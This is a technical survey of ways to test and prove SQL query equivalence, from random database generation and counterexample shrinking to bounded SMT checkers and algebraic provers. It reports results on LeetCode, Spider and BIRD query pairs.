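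### How well random search works

An and Rigger tested SQLWitness on 26,665 query pairs from six suites in four SQL dialects. About 85% of the pairs came from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, and each of these consists of a solution and a user's submission. The other suites pair reference queries with translations by language models. SQLWitness processed every pair, taking 0.12 seconds on average. Polygon, the fastest of the competing tools, took 0.57 seconds, and ParSEval took 3.39. In pair-by-pair comparisons, Polygon was typically 2.1 times slower than SQLWitness, and ParSEval was typically 16.4 times slower.

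SQLWitness also found differences in more of the query pairs than its competitors did, by between 5.34 and 88.4 percentage points. The top figure can only come from SEDE, a suite of SQL Server queries based on data from the Stack Exchange sites. SQLWitness found differences in 90.51% of the pairs there, while the competitors that model SQL in logic could process at most 5% of them. That gap is mostly due to SQL Server features that those competitors don't support, not to a better search. ParSEval processed nearly all of SEDE and was the closest competitor on Spider and BIRD, where SQLWitness found differences in 24.79% and 50.62% of the pairs.

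Nobody knows how many pairs in these suites are inequivalent, so An and Rigger took the 1,111 Spider and BIRD pairs that at least one tool had separated and counted how often SQLWitness separated each one in ten runs. It separated 923 in every run and another 138 in some runs but not all. Among 108 pairs whose difference depended on DISTINCT, as with A and B, it separated 91.7%. Among 180 pairs whose difference depended on missing values, it separated 96.7%, while ParSEval separated 60.6%.

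The 50 pairs that it never separated failed for three reasons.

- In 21 pairs, several values had to coincide in a way that random sampling didn't produce.
- In 18 pairs, the pool lacked a necessary value. Sorting by longitude and sorting by ABS(longitude), which ignores the minus sign, give different orders only if some longitude is negative, and the pools contained no negative numbers.
- In 11 pairs, the result depended on the order in which rows had entered the database.

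The method's success depends mostly on which values it chooses. When An and Rigger removed the queries' constants from the value pools, the share of BIRD query pairs that the method separated fell from 50.62% to 16.04%. On LeetCode, removing the constants made little difference, but removing NULL as well reduced the share from 28.37% to 11.49%.

An agent can rerun the search on hard pairs of queries. In the evaluation, the search separated one pair, which compared COUNT(id) with COUNT(DISTINCT uuid) over three joined tables, in only one run out of ten. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs would find the difference about 65% of the time and take roughly a second. The agent can also lower the stopping threshold to 0.01, but this made the search about ten times slower and separated only around 2% more pairs. An and Rigger suggest using a slower, solver-based tool such as VeriEQL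 to check any pair that the search doesn't separate. SQLWitness missed between 7% and 9% of the pairs that its two best competitors separated on Spider and BIRD, so this second check would find some real differences.

### When the answer depends on the database product

An and Rigger use the two ways of averaging ages, AVG and SUM divided by COUNT, to show why they run queries instead of modelling them. In their full example, both queries also select only employees who are at least 20 and work in the department with code 'CS'. From these constants, SQLWitness adds 19, 20, 21 and 'CS' to the pools, and it eventually generates a CS department with two employees, aged 20 and 21.

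| Database system | AVG(age) | SUM(age)/COUNT(age) |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 20.5 | 20 |
| PostgreSQL | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

The two queries return different results for these two employees on SQLite and PostgreSQL, which proves that they are inequivalent there, but they return the same result on MySQL and on SQL Server. An agent that tested a MySQL query on a local copy in SQLite could therefore raise a false alarm, and one that tested a PostgreSQL query on SQL Server could miss a real difference. Matching results do not make the average correct either, because both queries drop the half year on SQL Server.

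MySQL treats || as "or", while SQLite and PostgreSQL use it to join pieces of text. SQLite does this before multiplying, PostgreSQL after, so the expression 3 * 2 || '1' is true in MySQL, 63 in SQLite and 61 in PostgreSQL. A logical model of SQL would need a separate rule for each product, whereas An and Rigger added PostgreSQL to SQLWitness with 28 lines of code. An agent should run these tests on the same product, and preferably the same version, as the database it will query. An empty scratch database is enough, since the generator supplies all the rows.

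### Shrinking a large counterexample

Sometimes a difference first appears on a large database, for instance when someone runs an old report and its replacement on last year's orders and gets different totals. That proves the queries aren't equivalent but hardly explains why. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (Miao, Roy and Yang, 2019) presents RATest, which looks for the smallest part of such a database on which the two queries still return different results. Unlike the generators, RATest cannot find a difference if the queries return the same result on the original data, but the rows it selects contain names and values that people recognise.

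In the RATest paper's example, an instructor asks for students who registered for exactly one computer science course, but a student's query finds those who registered for one or more. The test data has 11 rows. Mary registered for two computer science courses, so the student's query returns her and the correct query does not. RATest traces which input rows put her in the wrong result. Let m stand for Mary's row in the table of students, and x and y for her two registrations.

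- The wrong query lists Mary if m and at least one of x and y are present.
- The right query finds her in the same way but removes her if m, x and y are all present.
- The results therefore differ on Mary only if the database contains m, x and y.

RATest writes this as a logical formula and uses a solver to satisfy it with as few rows as possible. It adds a rule for each foreign key, so that a registration is kept only if its student is also kept. In this example, the solver keeps three of the 11 rows.

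Miao and colleagues tested the method on 170 wrong queries from a university course, using a database of 100,000 rows. The counterexamples contained 3.52 rows on average and took 3.80 seconds each to find. RATest saved time by checking only one row on which the results differed. Checking every such row took 26.29 seconds and produced counterexamples of the same average size.

Counterexamples are harder to shrink when the queries compute counts or averages, because removing almost any row changes the value. For these queries, RATest looks for a row that one query aggregates and the other does not. A query about customers with at least 1,000 orders may need 1,000 rows before it returns anything, so RATest can also replace the threshold with a smaller number. On one benchmark query, this reduced the average counterexample from 25.3 rows to 7.5. The smaller database may still explain the mistake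 well, but it distinguishes the altered queries and not necessarily the original ones, so an agent should not present it as proof that the originals differ.

Miao and colleagues gave RATest to a class of about 170 students. Those who used it scored higher on the two hardest questions for which it was available, averaging 98.0 versus 92.4 on one and 94.4 versus 89.8 on the other. Students chose whether to use it, so differences in diligence may account for part of the gap.

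An and Rigger used a simpler method to shrink their own counterexamples. They deleted one row at a time and kept each deletion if the two queries' results still differed. This works for any query that the database system can run. It stops when deleting any single remaining row would make the results match, but a smaller counterexample may still exist.

### What a difference proves

If two queries return different results on a database that satisfies the declared constraints, they are not equivalent, whether a solver, a random generator or a person chose the rows. However, a generator enforces only those constraints, so it could produce a cancelled order with a completion date. A difference that depends on such a row may never occur in the shop's data.

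Ties are a less obvious exception. An and Rigger describe two queries that differ only in the order of the joined tables. Each groups the rows, sorts the groups by size and keeps the first with LIMIT 1. When two groups are the same size, MySQL returns 0 for one query and −1 for the other, although the queries have the same meaning. Inserting the rows in a different order can make both return −1. An and Rigger count the mismatch as a genuine difference because users would see it. For an agent, it shows that the question needs a rule for ties, not that either translation is wrong. If a difference disappears when the agent reloads the same rows in another order, a tie probably caused it.

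A failed search does not prove that two queries are equivalent. SQLWitness can report them as potentially equivalent because they are, because its pools lack the negative numbers that would separate them, or because it never generated the right combination of rows. Its success rates on Spider and BIRD give some reason for confidence, but they come only from pairs that at least one tool had separated, so they leave out differences that no tool found.

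Finding a database on which two queries differ doesn't show which query is right, even when one of them is the reference. In the Amador County example, the reference leaves out the school without a name, but someone who asked how many schools the county has would probably want it counted, as it is in the candidate's answer.

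## Searching all small databases with a solver

Random search can miss a difference between two queries even when a database with two or three rows would reveal it. A bounded equivalence checker takes a limit K and either finds a database with at most K rows per table on which the queries return different results, or establishes that no such database exists.

The checker describes all these databases in one logical formula, with unknowns in place of values, and passes the formula to an SMT solver. It cannot try the databases one by one because a single column of numbers already allows far too many. VeriEQL, the checker that He and colleagues built, puts both complete queries into the formula and adds the condition that their results differ. XData and ParSEval also use solvers, but each of their formulas targets one kind of mistake or one set of branches.

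### One unknown row

Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the encoding with a table R and two short queries:

```sql
-- Query 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;

-- Query 2
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Let K be 1, and let x stand for the id of the single row in R. Query 1 returns at most one row, r1, and Query 2 returns at most one row, r2. Each of these rows has a deletion flag, which is true if the row is absent. The formula has three parts, and a solution must satisfy all of them:

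1. If x > 1, then r1 is present and its id is x. If x ≤ 1, then r1 is deleted.
2. If x > 2, then r2 is present and its id is x. If x ≤ 2, then r2 is deleted.
3. The results differ: either only one of r1 and r2 is present, or both are present with different ids.

When x is 1 or less, both rows are deleted. When x is 3 or more, both are present with the same id, so the only whole number that works is 2. The solver derives this from the inequalities without trying values in turn, and the checker converts it into a table with one row, whose id is 2. Query 1 returns that row and Query 2 returns nothing.

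If the condition in Query 2 were id >= 2, no whole number would satisfy the formula. The solver would report no solution, which would prove that the two queries agree on every table with at most one row.

### Why candidates A and B need two orders

VeriEQL encodes longer queries one operation at a time. Each operation has its own unknown output rows, and the formula ties them to the operation's input rows. A filter has one output row for each input row and deletes that output row unless the condition is true. A join has one output row for each pair of input rows. COUNT produces a single row containing the number of input rows still present. To handle missing values, VeriEQL represents each value as a NULL flag and an ordinary value that matters only if the flag is off.

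Integrity constraints become conditions on the same unknowns. Suppose the shop's customers table has two unknown rows with ids c1 and c2. The primary key requires that neither id is NULL and that c1 ≠ c2. The foreign key requires the customer_id of every order to equal the id of some customer. As He and colleagues define it, the foreign key also excludes orders with no customer_id, which PostgreSQL normally allows. A search that follows their definition would therefore miss the error in the NOT IN query, which returns no customers if any order lacks a customer_id.

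Candidate A counts the rows of the join, and candidate B counts the distinct customers in it. With K = 1 there is one customer and one order, so the join has only one possible row. Both queries return 1 if that row is present and 0 if it is deleted, so the formula has no solution.

With K = 2 the join has four possible rows, and the solver can make more of them present than there are different customers. One solution deletes the second customer and gives both orders to the first:

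| Table | Rows |
|---|---|
| customers | id 1, name Ada |
| orders | id 1, customer_id 1, total 101, status completed |
| | id 2, customer_id 1, total 101, status completed |

A returns 2 and B returns 1. VeriEQL starts at K = 1 and raises the limit step by step, so it never reports a counterexample with a hundred orders if one with two orders exists.

VeriEQL can check whether the results differ under bag or list semantics. For lists, it sorts each result, moves the deleted rows to the end, and compares the remaining rows position by position.

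### VeriEQL on 24,455 query pairs

He et al. ran VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries, with a limit of ten minutes per pair. Nearly all the pairs were LeetCode submissions matched with a correct solution. VeriEQL could encode about 77% of the pairs. It found counterexamples for 3,586 LeetCode pairs, and in 3,584 of these the two queries returned different results when the researchers ran them on MySQL. The other two pairs failed to do so because of a MySQL bug, which its developers confirmed and classed as serious.

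The researchers also reported 17 LeetCode problems whose official tests had accepted faulty submissions. LeetCode had fixed 13 of these problems by the time the paper went to press. Most often, the official tests lacked a NULL that would have exposed the mistake.

Without the integrity constraints, VeriEQL reported 11,390 counterexamples on LeetCode, of which only 2,754 were genuine. It also found fewer real differences than it did with the constraints, presumably because it stops at the first counterexample even if that database violates them. An agent that calls such a checker should pass it every constraint the schema declares.

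The 2024 version of VeriEQL does not accept LIMIT or correlated subqueries, which refer to a row of the outer query. It allows ORDER BY only at the end of a query. It treats text and dates as whole numbers, so it can compare two dates but cannot extract the year from a date.

The computation needed grows quickly with K. A join of three tables has K³ possible rows, which is 125 for K = 5 and 1,000 for K = 10. Among the LeetCode pairs for which VeriEQL found no counterexample, it finished the search within the ten-minute limit for 71% at K = 5, 28% at K = 10 and 3% at K = 100.

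*Bound to be Complete* attributes the heavy computation to the encoding. For one pair of Spider queries with 29 syntax elements in total, an encoding like VeriEQL's produces a formula with 2,916 elements at K = 1 and 18,001 at K = 3. Much of the formula describes intermediate rows, and comparing two bags of unknown rows adds more elements.

The paper's checker, SQLution, writes each query as a function f(t) that gives the number of times a row t appears in the result. It then looks for a database and a row t for which the two queries' functions differ, f1(t) ≠ f2(t). SQLution handled all 997 Spider pairs tested, whereas Polygon, an earlier bounded checker, handled 716. Among the inequivalent pairs that both checkers could tell apart, SQLution took less than half as long as Polygon on 92.9%. It still limits the number of different rows per table, so although the search is faster, an unsuccessful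 one proves no more than before.

### SpotIt and the BIRD scores

SpotIt applies VeriEQL to text-to-SQL benchmarks. It extends the part of SQL that the solver can handle, because benchmark questions often involve names and dates. It encodes a date as three whole numbers for the year, month and day, with rules for month lengths and leap years. A query can then select the orders of 1996 by extracting the year. SpotIt also adds text operations, such as matching the beginning of a name, and SQL's automatic conversions between text, numbers and dates. Across ten text-to-SQL systems, these additions raised the share of query pairs that the checker could encode from 84–87% to 94–97%.

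For each pair, SpotIt searches with K = 1 and raises the limit to 5 unless it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It then loads the counterexample into SQLite and runs both queries to check that their results differ. Between 93% and 96% of the solver's counterexamples passed this check, depending on the system. The failures came mainly from simplifications in the encoding and from queries whose result SQL does not fully determine. In one example, the queries used LIMIT 1 to pick the author of the most viewed post, but two posts tied because their view counts were NULL. VeriEQL's model and SQLite broke the tie differently for one of the queries, so the predicted difference did not appear.

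A counterexample that exposes an error in a query from one of the ten systems is an ordinary database, so SpotIt can also run the other systems' queries for the same question on it. This takes almost no extra computation and can catch errors in queries that the solver couldn't encode.

Klopfenstein and colleagues checked only the queries from the BIRD development set that BIRD's own test data had accepted. For every system, the solver took less than 4 seconds on average to find a counterexample. The table shows the four systems with the highest official scores, with ranks among all ten in brackets.

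| System | BIRD's test data | SpotIt | SpotIt with reused counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% (1) | 58.80% (3) | 57.82% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 59.84% (1) | 59.13% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 55.87% (6) | 55.02% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 59.45% (2) | 59.00% (2) |

The ten scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and reusing counterexamples lowered them by up to one more point. For CSC-SQL, the full drop is 207 queries that matched the reference on BIRD's data but differ from it on some other small database. One BIRD question asks how many male patients with Behcet's disease had tests between 1995 and 1997. As with A and B, one query counts examinations and the other counts distinct patients, and both return 2 on BIRD's data.

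These lower scores are a stricter measure of agreement with the reference queries, but they don't show that 207 answers were wrong. A manual check of a sample found that the reference was at fault more often than not. The scores can also still be too high, because a query that the solver cannot encode or finish checking in time counts as correct unless a counterexample from another system shows that it differs from the reference. SpotIt also follows BIRD in comparing results as sets, so a candidate that lists Ada's id twice still passes.

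Raising K from 1 to 2 produced many more counterexamples for CSC-SQL, but raising it beyond 3 added few. This fits the shop example, where a missing DISTINCT can't change the result until there are two rows. K = 3 would be a sensible first limit for an agent that has to answer within seconds.

Coverage was much lower on Spider 2.0, the benchmark built from business databases. On its 135 SQLite questions, SpotIt could encode 60.9% of the query pairs for OmniSQL and 50.9% for GPT-5. The cause was SQL features that SpotIt doesn't support, not the size of the databases. Over half of the unsupported queries (52.6%) use window functions, which compute a value for each row from a group of related rows, such as a customer's rank by spending. SpotIt still found databases on which 16 of OmniSQL's 46 accepted queries and 8 of GPT-5's 57 returned different results from their reference queries. Agents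 most need to check business queries, so the high coverage on BIRD understates the problem.

### Are the counterexamples realistic?

A solver can use any values that satisfy the formula, so the database it generates may include a customer named "2147483648" or a team with a playing speed of −2. Strange names do no harm if the queries would also differ on ordinary ones. But some differences depend on a value that could never occur in the real data, and a user may reasonably object to rejecting a query because of such a difference.

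Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, respond by mining extra constraints from an example database and adding them to the formula. There are five kinds:

- The values of a numeric column lie within a certain range.
- A column contains only values from a short list, such as a set of status codes.
- A column contains no NULLs.
- One column determines another, as a country code determines the country's name.
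- One numeric column is never larger, or never smaller, than another in the same row.

Some of these patterns hold only by chance in the example data. For example, all the patients in it may be between 30 and 60 years old, but a real patient could be 70. SpotIt+ therefore has a language model judge whether each pattern would hold in other data and lets it widen ranges that are too narrow. For BIRD's 11 databases, mining produced 6,264 constraints, and the model kept 1,916. Mining took about five minutes and the model's review about two and a half hours, but a company would need to do this only once per database.

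The review matters for one BIRD question, which asks about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The generated query uses > 8000, while the reference uses BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000, which includes 8000. The two can return different results only if the database has a district with an average of exactly 8000. In BIRD's data the averages run from 8110 to 12541, so a range constraint copied from the data would rule out the counterexample. The language model relaxed that range, and SpotIt+ found a database with an average income of 8000, a district in Prague and real account types. The generated query was the correct one, because the question excludes 8000.

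The new paper also reports a rerun of SpotIt without mined constraints, in which CSC-SQL scored 60.10%, slightly more than in the original study. With the reviewed constraints, it scored 63.43%. Unrealistic data therefore explains about 3 of the 11 points that the system lost in the rerun, and the other 8 come from differences that remain when the data has to look realistic. The other nine systems regained 2.4 to 3.7 points with the constraints.

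The review changed the scores very little. With all the mined constraints and no review, CSC-SQL scored 63.56%, a difference of two questions from its score with the review. The constraints also reduced what the solver had to consider, which cut the average search time across the ten systems from 1.7 to 0.9 seconds per counterexample.

Mined constraints can still hide a difference between queries that matters once the data changes. For example, two queries for the average playing speed of a football team treat missing speeds differently. The generated query ignores them, while the reference query leaves them out of the sum but still counts their rows when it divides. BIRD's data has no missing speeds, so SpotIt+ assumes the column is never NULL and accepts the pair. That is reasonable for scoring a benchmark whose data will not change, but in a live database someone may later leave a speed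 blank, and the two averages will then differ.

An agent can run the search with and without the mined constraints. It should treat a difference that appears both times as serious. If a difference appears only without them, the agent can state which assumption rules it out, such as "every team has a recorded speed", and someone who knows the data can confirm or reject that assumption.

### What an empty search means

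If VeriEQL completes the search for K = 5 without finding a counterexample, the two queries agree on every legal database with at most five rows per table. This is a much stronger result than agreement on random databases of the same size. However, the queries could still differ when a table has six rows, and real tables have thousands or millions.

Two queries from the VeriEQL tests show how large a counterexample may have to be. Both look for airlines with more than 1,000 flights in a group, but one groups flights by year, month and day, and the other by day of the month alone. Their results differ if an airline has, say, 600 flights on 3 May and 600 on 3 June. Any counterexample needs over 1,000 flights, and VeriEQL never came close to searching databases of that size within ten minutes.

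VeriEQL reports a pair of queries as "checked" if time runs out after it has completed at least K = 1 without finding a difference. He et al. inspected all 34 "checked" pairs in a collection taken from earlier research papers. They judged 27 to be equivalent and 7 inequivalent, and two of the 7 needed more than 1,000 rows to show a difference. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites the 7 inequivalent pairs, about a fifth of the 34, as evidence that people put too much trust in a search that finds no difference.

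The results for the LeetCode pairs are more favourable. He and colleagues sampled 50 of the checked pairs and found all of them equivalent. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, but most everyday mistakes seem to show up in very small tables. Large constants are the main exception. If a query contains HAVING COUNT(*) > 1000, a search at K = 5 that finds no counterexample provides almost no evidence about that condition. An agent can detect such constants by reading the query.

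A search can also find no counterexample because the checker's model of SQL is inaccurate. According to An and Rigger, VeriEQL classifies AVG(age) and SUM(age)/COUNT(age) as equivalent, although they can return different averages on SQLite and PostgreSQL. Replaying counterexamples on a real database, as SpotIt does, removes false alarms but can't reveal differences that the model misses. A few seconds of random search on the real system would complement the solver.

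### When a fixed number of rows is enough

For some pairs of queries, finding no difference on any database up to a certain size proves that they are equivalent. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* shows how to compute that size from the queries.

The result covers conjunctive queries that mix DISTINCT with ordinary counting of duplicates. The paper's two queries for the names of VIP customers look like this in the shop's schema:

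```sql
-- V1
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM customers WHERE type = 'vip';

-- V2
SELECT name
FROM (SELECT DISTINCT id, name FROM customers WHERE type = 'vip') d;
```

Older theorems cover queries that remove all duplicates and queries that keep them all. For those, no table in a counterexample needs more rows than the number of times it appears in a query. This limit doesn't hold for V1 and V2. The customers table appears once in each, but they differ only when two VIP customers share a name, which takes two rows.

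The new theorem states that two inequivalent queries differ on some database with at most

2^w × |Q| rows in total.

|Q| is the number of times a query mentions a table, or the larger number if the two queries differ. The value w is the largest number of columns in any one mention whose different values produce extra copies of a result row. In V2, id is such a column, because two customers with the same name and different ids give two rows. V1 has no such column, so w is 1. |Q| is also 1, so the bound is 2, which is the size of the smallest counterexample.

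The proof builds a database from one of the queries. It gives each of these counted columns its own number of distinct values (N1, N2 and so on) and everything else a single fixed value. The number of copies of a given result row is then a polynomial in those numbers. For the VIP queries, V2 returns N copies of the name and V1 returns 1, so the difference is N − 1. This is zero when N = 1, so one row is not enough, and nonzero when N = 2.

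With several counted columns, the term N1 × N2 × ... × Nm always appears in the polynomial of the query from which the database was built. If the queries are inequivalent, that query can be chosen so that the other's polynomial lacks the term. By a theorem of Noga Alon, the two polynomials then differ at some point where every N is either 1 or 2, so two values per counted column are always enough. A mention with w such columns contributes at most 2^w rows, which gives the bound. This argument assumes that the queries agree when duplicates are ignored. If they don't, an even smaller database separates them.

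The bound can be large for wide tables. In another pair from the paper, both queries list customers who ordered electronics, but one lists a customer once per order line and the other once per different product. Both queries join three tables, one of which has six counted columns, so the bound is 2^6 × 3 = 192 rows. The queries don't use most of those columns, and merging the unused columns of each table into one column lowers w to 3 and the bound to 24.

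Keys reduce the bound further. A row's key determines its other values, so only counted columns that belong to a key can still multiply the bound. For the electronics queries, the theorem gives a bound of 2^2 × 3 = 12 rows. It also limits each table separately, and no table needs more than four rows. A completed search at K = 5, SpotIt's limit, would therefore settle whether two such queries are equivalent. Foreign keys leave the exponent unchanged as long as they don't form a cycle, though the tables they refer to can add to |Q|.

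Many queries that agents write fall outside the theorem:

- **Aggregates.** COUNT(*) and COUNT(DISTINCT ...) over a conjunctive query are covered, because they count the copies that the theorem is about. SUM, AVG and conditions such as HAVING COUNT(*) > 1000 are not.
- **Other operations.** Conjunctive queries have no OR, UNION, NOT IN, outer joins or LIMIT, and the theorem's definitions make no provision for NULL.
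- **Duplicate rows in tables.** The theorem assumes that no stored table contains the same row twice.
- **Some comparisons.** Many comparisons between a column and a constant are allowed, including total > 100. The theorem does not cover every range with both a lower and an upper limit, and it allows comparisons between two columns only if keys tie both to the result row.
- **Some queries on tables with keys.** The proof can fail when a counted column also appears outside the key of another table.

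Candidate B belongs to the last group. It counts the customer ids with at least one qualifying order, but customer_id is not the key of orders. The paper lists this pattern, counting the customers who placed an order, as an open case. B and C are equivalent as long as the foreign key holds, so a bounded search will never find a difference between them, and the theorem gives no K at which the search could stop. Proving that they agree on every legal database requires a prover that reasons about tables of any size.

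## Proving that two queries agree on every database

A prover turns each query into a formula that describes its result on a database of any size. It then tries to show that the two formulas always have the same value.

### Queries as arithmetic

The formula usually gives the multiplicity of a row, which is the number of copies of that row in the query's result. Earlier machine-checked proofs about SQL had treated tables as lists, and according to *HoTTSQL* (2016), such proofs quickly became complicated even for simple queries. With multiplicities, proving two queries equal means proving two algebraic expressions equal. Cosette, the prover that Chu and colleagues built, works this way. The main translations are short:

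| SQL | Copies of row t in the result |
|---|---|
| Table R | R(t) |
| R with a WHERE condition | R(t) × [condition], where [condition] is 1 if t satisfies it and 0 otherwise |
| R UNION ALL S | R(t) + S(t) |
| R joined with S | R(u) × S(v), if t combines the rows u and v |
| SELECT x FROM R | Σ R(u) × [u.x = t], summed over all possible rows u |
| SELECT DISTINCT * FROM R | ‖R(t)‖, which is 0 if R(t) is 0 and 1 otherwise |

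A semiring is a number system in which addition and multiplication follow the usual laws, but subtraction need not be possible. A U-semiring also has the unlimited sum Σ and the operation ‖ ‖, with laws for both. Because there are infinitely many possible rows, a prover that used only finite numbers would have to show at each step that the sum stays finite. Cosette avoids this by allowing infinite multiplicities.

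Chu and colleagues give a simple example. One query combines R and S with UNION ALL and then keeps the rows that satisfy a condition b. The other filters S and R separately and then combines them. Their expressions are

b(t) × (R(t) + S(t)) and b(t) × S(t) + b(t) × R(t).

Multiplying out the brackets and swapping the two terms turns the first expression into the second. R and S can be any tables, so these two steps prove the queries equivalent on databases of every size.

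The same kind of rewriting works for candidates B and C. Let q(o) be 1 if order o is completed and over 100, and 0 otherwise. Each candidate adds up a 0 or a 1 for every possible customer id k:

- B adds ‖Σ customers(c) × orders(o) × q(o) × [o.customer_id = c.id] × [c.id = k]‖, summed over c and o.
- C adds ‖Σ orders(o) × q(o) × [o.customer_id = k]‖, summed over o.

The foreign key guarantees that if an order has customer_id k, some customer has that id, and the primary key guarantees that there is only one. The sum of customers(c) × [c.id = k] over all c is therefore exactly 1 whenever such an order exists, and multiplying C's expression by it changes nothing. The result is

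‖Σ customers(c) × orders(o) × q(o) × [o.customer_id = k] × [c.id = k]‖.

Since c.id equals k, the condition o.customer_id = k is the same as o.customer_id = c.id, which is B's expression. B and C therefore always return the same count. An order with no customer_id adds nothing to either count.

According to *Proving Cypher Query Equivalence* (2025), UDP, an algebraic prover that followed Cosette, finds proofs automatically. It uses the laws of U-semirings to bring both expressions to a standard form, then checks whether they match apart from variable names. Whether they match depends heavily on how the conditions are written. Wang, Pan and Cheung point out in *QED* (2024) that UDP cannot match a + b = 0 with a = −b, and that it has no model of NULL.

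### Matching rows one to one

An SMT solver can easily prove that a + b = 0 and a = −b are equivalent. EQUITAS, a prover from Georgia Tech, uses such a solver to compare queries under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows. It represents an arbitrary row of each query's result with two formulas, one for the condition under which the row appears and one for its column values. If the solver proves that each result contains every row of the other, the queries are equivalent in this sense.

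This method cannot count duplicate rows. In *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics*, Zhou, Arulraj and colleagues (2020) compare a query that lists the department and location of each employee with one that first groups employees by those two columns. If three employees share a department and a location, the first query returns three identical rows and the second returns one. EQUITAS would miss this difference because it would still find each row of one result in the other.

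Their own prover, SPES, looks for a one-to-one match between the rows of the two results. It first shows that the queries always return the same number of rows, which guarantees that a match exists, and then shows that matched rows are always identical. In another of the paper's examples, both queries add up salaries by location:

- One query keeps employees whose department number plus 5 is 15 and groups them by location.
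- The other keeps employees whose department number is 10 and groups them by location and department.

SPES works upwards from the tables. Both queries join the same two tables, so it matches each joined row with itself. The solver confirms that a row passes one filter exactly when it passes the other, since v + 5 = 15 is equivalent to v = 10. SPES then checks that any two remaining rows share a group in one query exactly when they share a group in the other. This holds because every remaining employee is in department 10. The queries therefore produce matching groups and add up the same salaries in each.

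Zhou and colleagues tested SPES on 232 pairs of equivalent queries from the test suite of Apache Calcite, software that many data systems use to plan queries. Each pair consists of a query and the version Calcite's optimisation rules produced from it. SPES proved 95 pairs under bag semantics, while EQUITAS proved 67, but only under set semantics. UDP proved 34 under bag semantics according to the paper's results table, although the abstract gives 30. SPES took 0.05 seconds on average for the pairs it proved, a third of the time EQUITAS took.

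SPES could process only 120 of the 232 pairs. The others used unsupported features, such as the type conversion CAST, or contained syntax that Calcite could not compile. Of the 25 pairs that SPES processed but failed to prove equivalent, 21 needed rewriting rules that it lacked, mostly for combinations of UNION and aggregates. The other four depended on integrity constraints that it did not support.

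### Reducing unlimited sums to integer arithmetic

SPES requires the two queries to have a similar structure after it rewrites them. *Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) returns to multiplicity expressions and compares their values instead of their form. An SMT solver can compare ordinary integer expressions but cannot directly handle a sum over infinitely many possible rows, so the paper's prover, SQLSolver, replaces each such sum with ordinary integer arithmetic.

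This pair of queries on the shop's orders follows one of the paper's examples:

```sql
-- Query 1
SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE total <= 100
UNION ALL
SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE id < 500 AND total > 100;

-- Query 2
SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE id < 500 OR total <= 100;
```

Assume that totals are whole numbers and never NULL. (If order 400 had no total, only Query 2 would return its customer_id.) SQLSolver's method then proves the pair in four steps:

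1. **Name the sums.** For some customer_id, let v1 and v2 be the numbers of copies from the two halves of Query 1, and v3 the number from Query 2. The queries differ only if v1 + v2 ≠ v3 is possible.
2. **Look at one row.** An order with that customer_id and a total of at most 100 adds (1, 0, 1) to (v1, v2, v3). One with that customer_id, a total above 100 and an id below 500 adds (0, 1, 1). Any other order adds nothing.
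3. **Allow any number of rows.** If there are m rows of the first sort and n of the second, the totals are m × (1, 0, 1) + n × (0, 1, 1), or (m, n, m + n).
4. **Ask the solver.** It looks for whole numbers m and n for which m + n ≠ m + n. None exist, so the queries are equivalent.

The solver has to handle only the two unknowns m and n, however many orders the table holds. Such a reduction always exists when the conditions involve only adding and comparing whole numbers. Real queries often go beyond this, so Ding and colleagues extended the method to nested sums, text and products. SQLSolver replaces a product of two unknowns with a new unknown, and keeps only the fact that the product is zero exactly when at least one of its factors is zero. A proof based on this weaker information is still valid, but some true equivalences become unprovable.

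SQLSolver also models what aggregate functions compute, so it can compare a query that counts rows by group with one that counts them in a subquery and then adds up the counts. UDP and SPES cannot prove the two equivalent because the queries contain different numbers of aggregate functions.

SQLSolver proved all 232 Calcite pairs, while UDP, SPES and a third earlier prover, WeTune, together proved 121. It also proved 114 of 127 pairs from the optimisation rules of Spark SQL, another query engine, and 19 of 22 pairs based on TPC-H, where the earlier provers had proved none. The 13 unproved Spark pairs mostly use SQL features that SQLSolver does not model. Because these test sets contain only equivalent pairs, they measure how often a prover succeeds, but not whether it would wrongly declare different queries equivalent. Confidence in a "proved" verdict therefore has to come from the mathematical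 argument for the method, which Ding and colleagues sketch.

### QED and its complete fragment

Wang and colleagues' prover, QED, also starts from multiplicities and uses an SMT solver to simplify and compare them. It has a decision procedure for queries made up of filters, computed columns, joins and UNION ALL, with primary keys. It always reaches the right answer for these queries if the solver can decide their conditions. For DISTINCT and GROUP BY, QED uses a more general method that may fail.

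Suppose one query joins a table with itself and returns the left-hand row of each pair, while another returns the right-hand row. The results are the same, but a solver that compares the conditions "t is the left row" and "t is the right row" finds a difference. QED handles this in three steps:

1. It rewrites each query as a sum of terms, each of which lists the table rows involved and a condition on them.
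2. It splits each term into cases according to the order of the rows taken from the same table. With two rows, the left one may come before the right one, after it or be the same row. QED then renames the rows so that the smaller always comes first.
3. It groups the terms that use the same tables and asks the solver whether each group's conditions always add up to the same number in both queries.

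After the second step, both queries return one copy of the smaller row and one of the larger for each pair of different rows. For each row paired with itself, they return one copy of that row. The solver can then prove that the queries agree.

QED's treatment of constraints matters more for business queries. The following pair adapts one of the paper's examples to the shop:

```sql
-- Join, then add up
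SELECT o.customer_id, SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id
GROUP BY o.customer_id;

-- Add up, then join
SELECT s.customer_id, s.spent
FROM (SELECT customer_id, SUM(total) AS spent
      FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id) s
JOIN customers c ON s.customer_id = c.id;
```

The two queries agree only if customers.id is unique, which the primary key guarantees. A repeated id would double the sum in the first query and produce two rows in the second. A prover also has to show that the two SUMs are equal, although the first reads only orders with a matching customer and the second reads all orders. Both queries return rows only for customers that exist, so QED assumes the customer exists when it compares the sums. SPES has rules for primary keys, but none of them fits this case.

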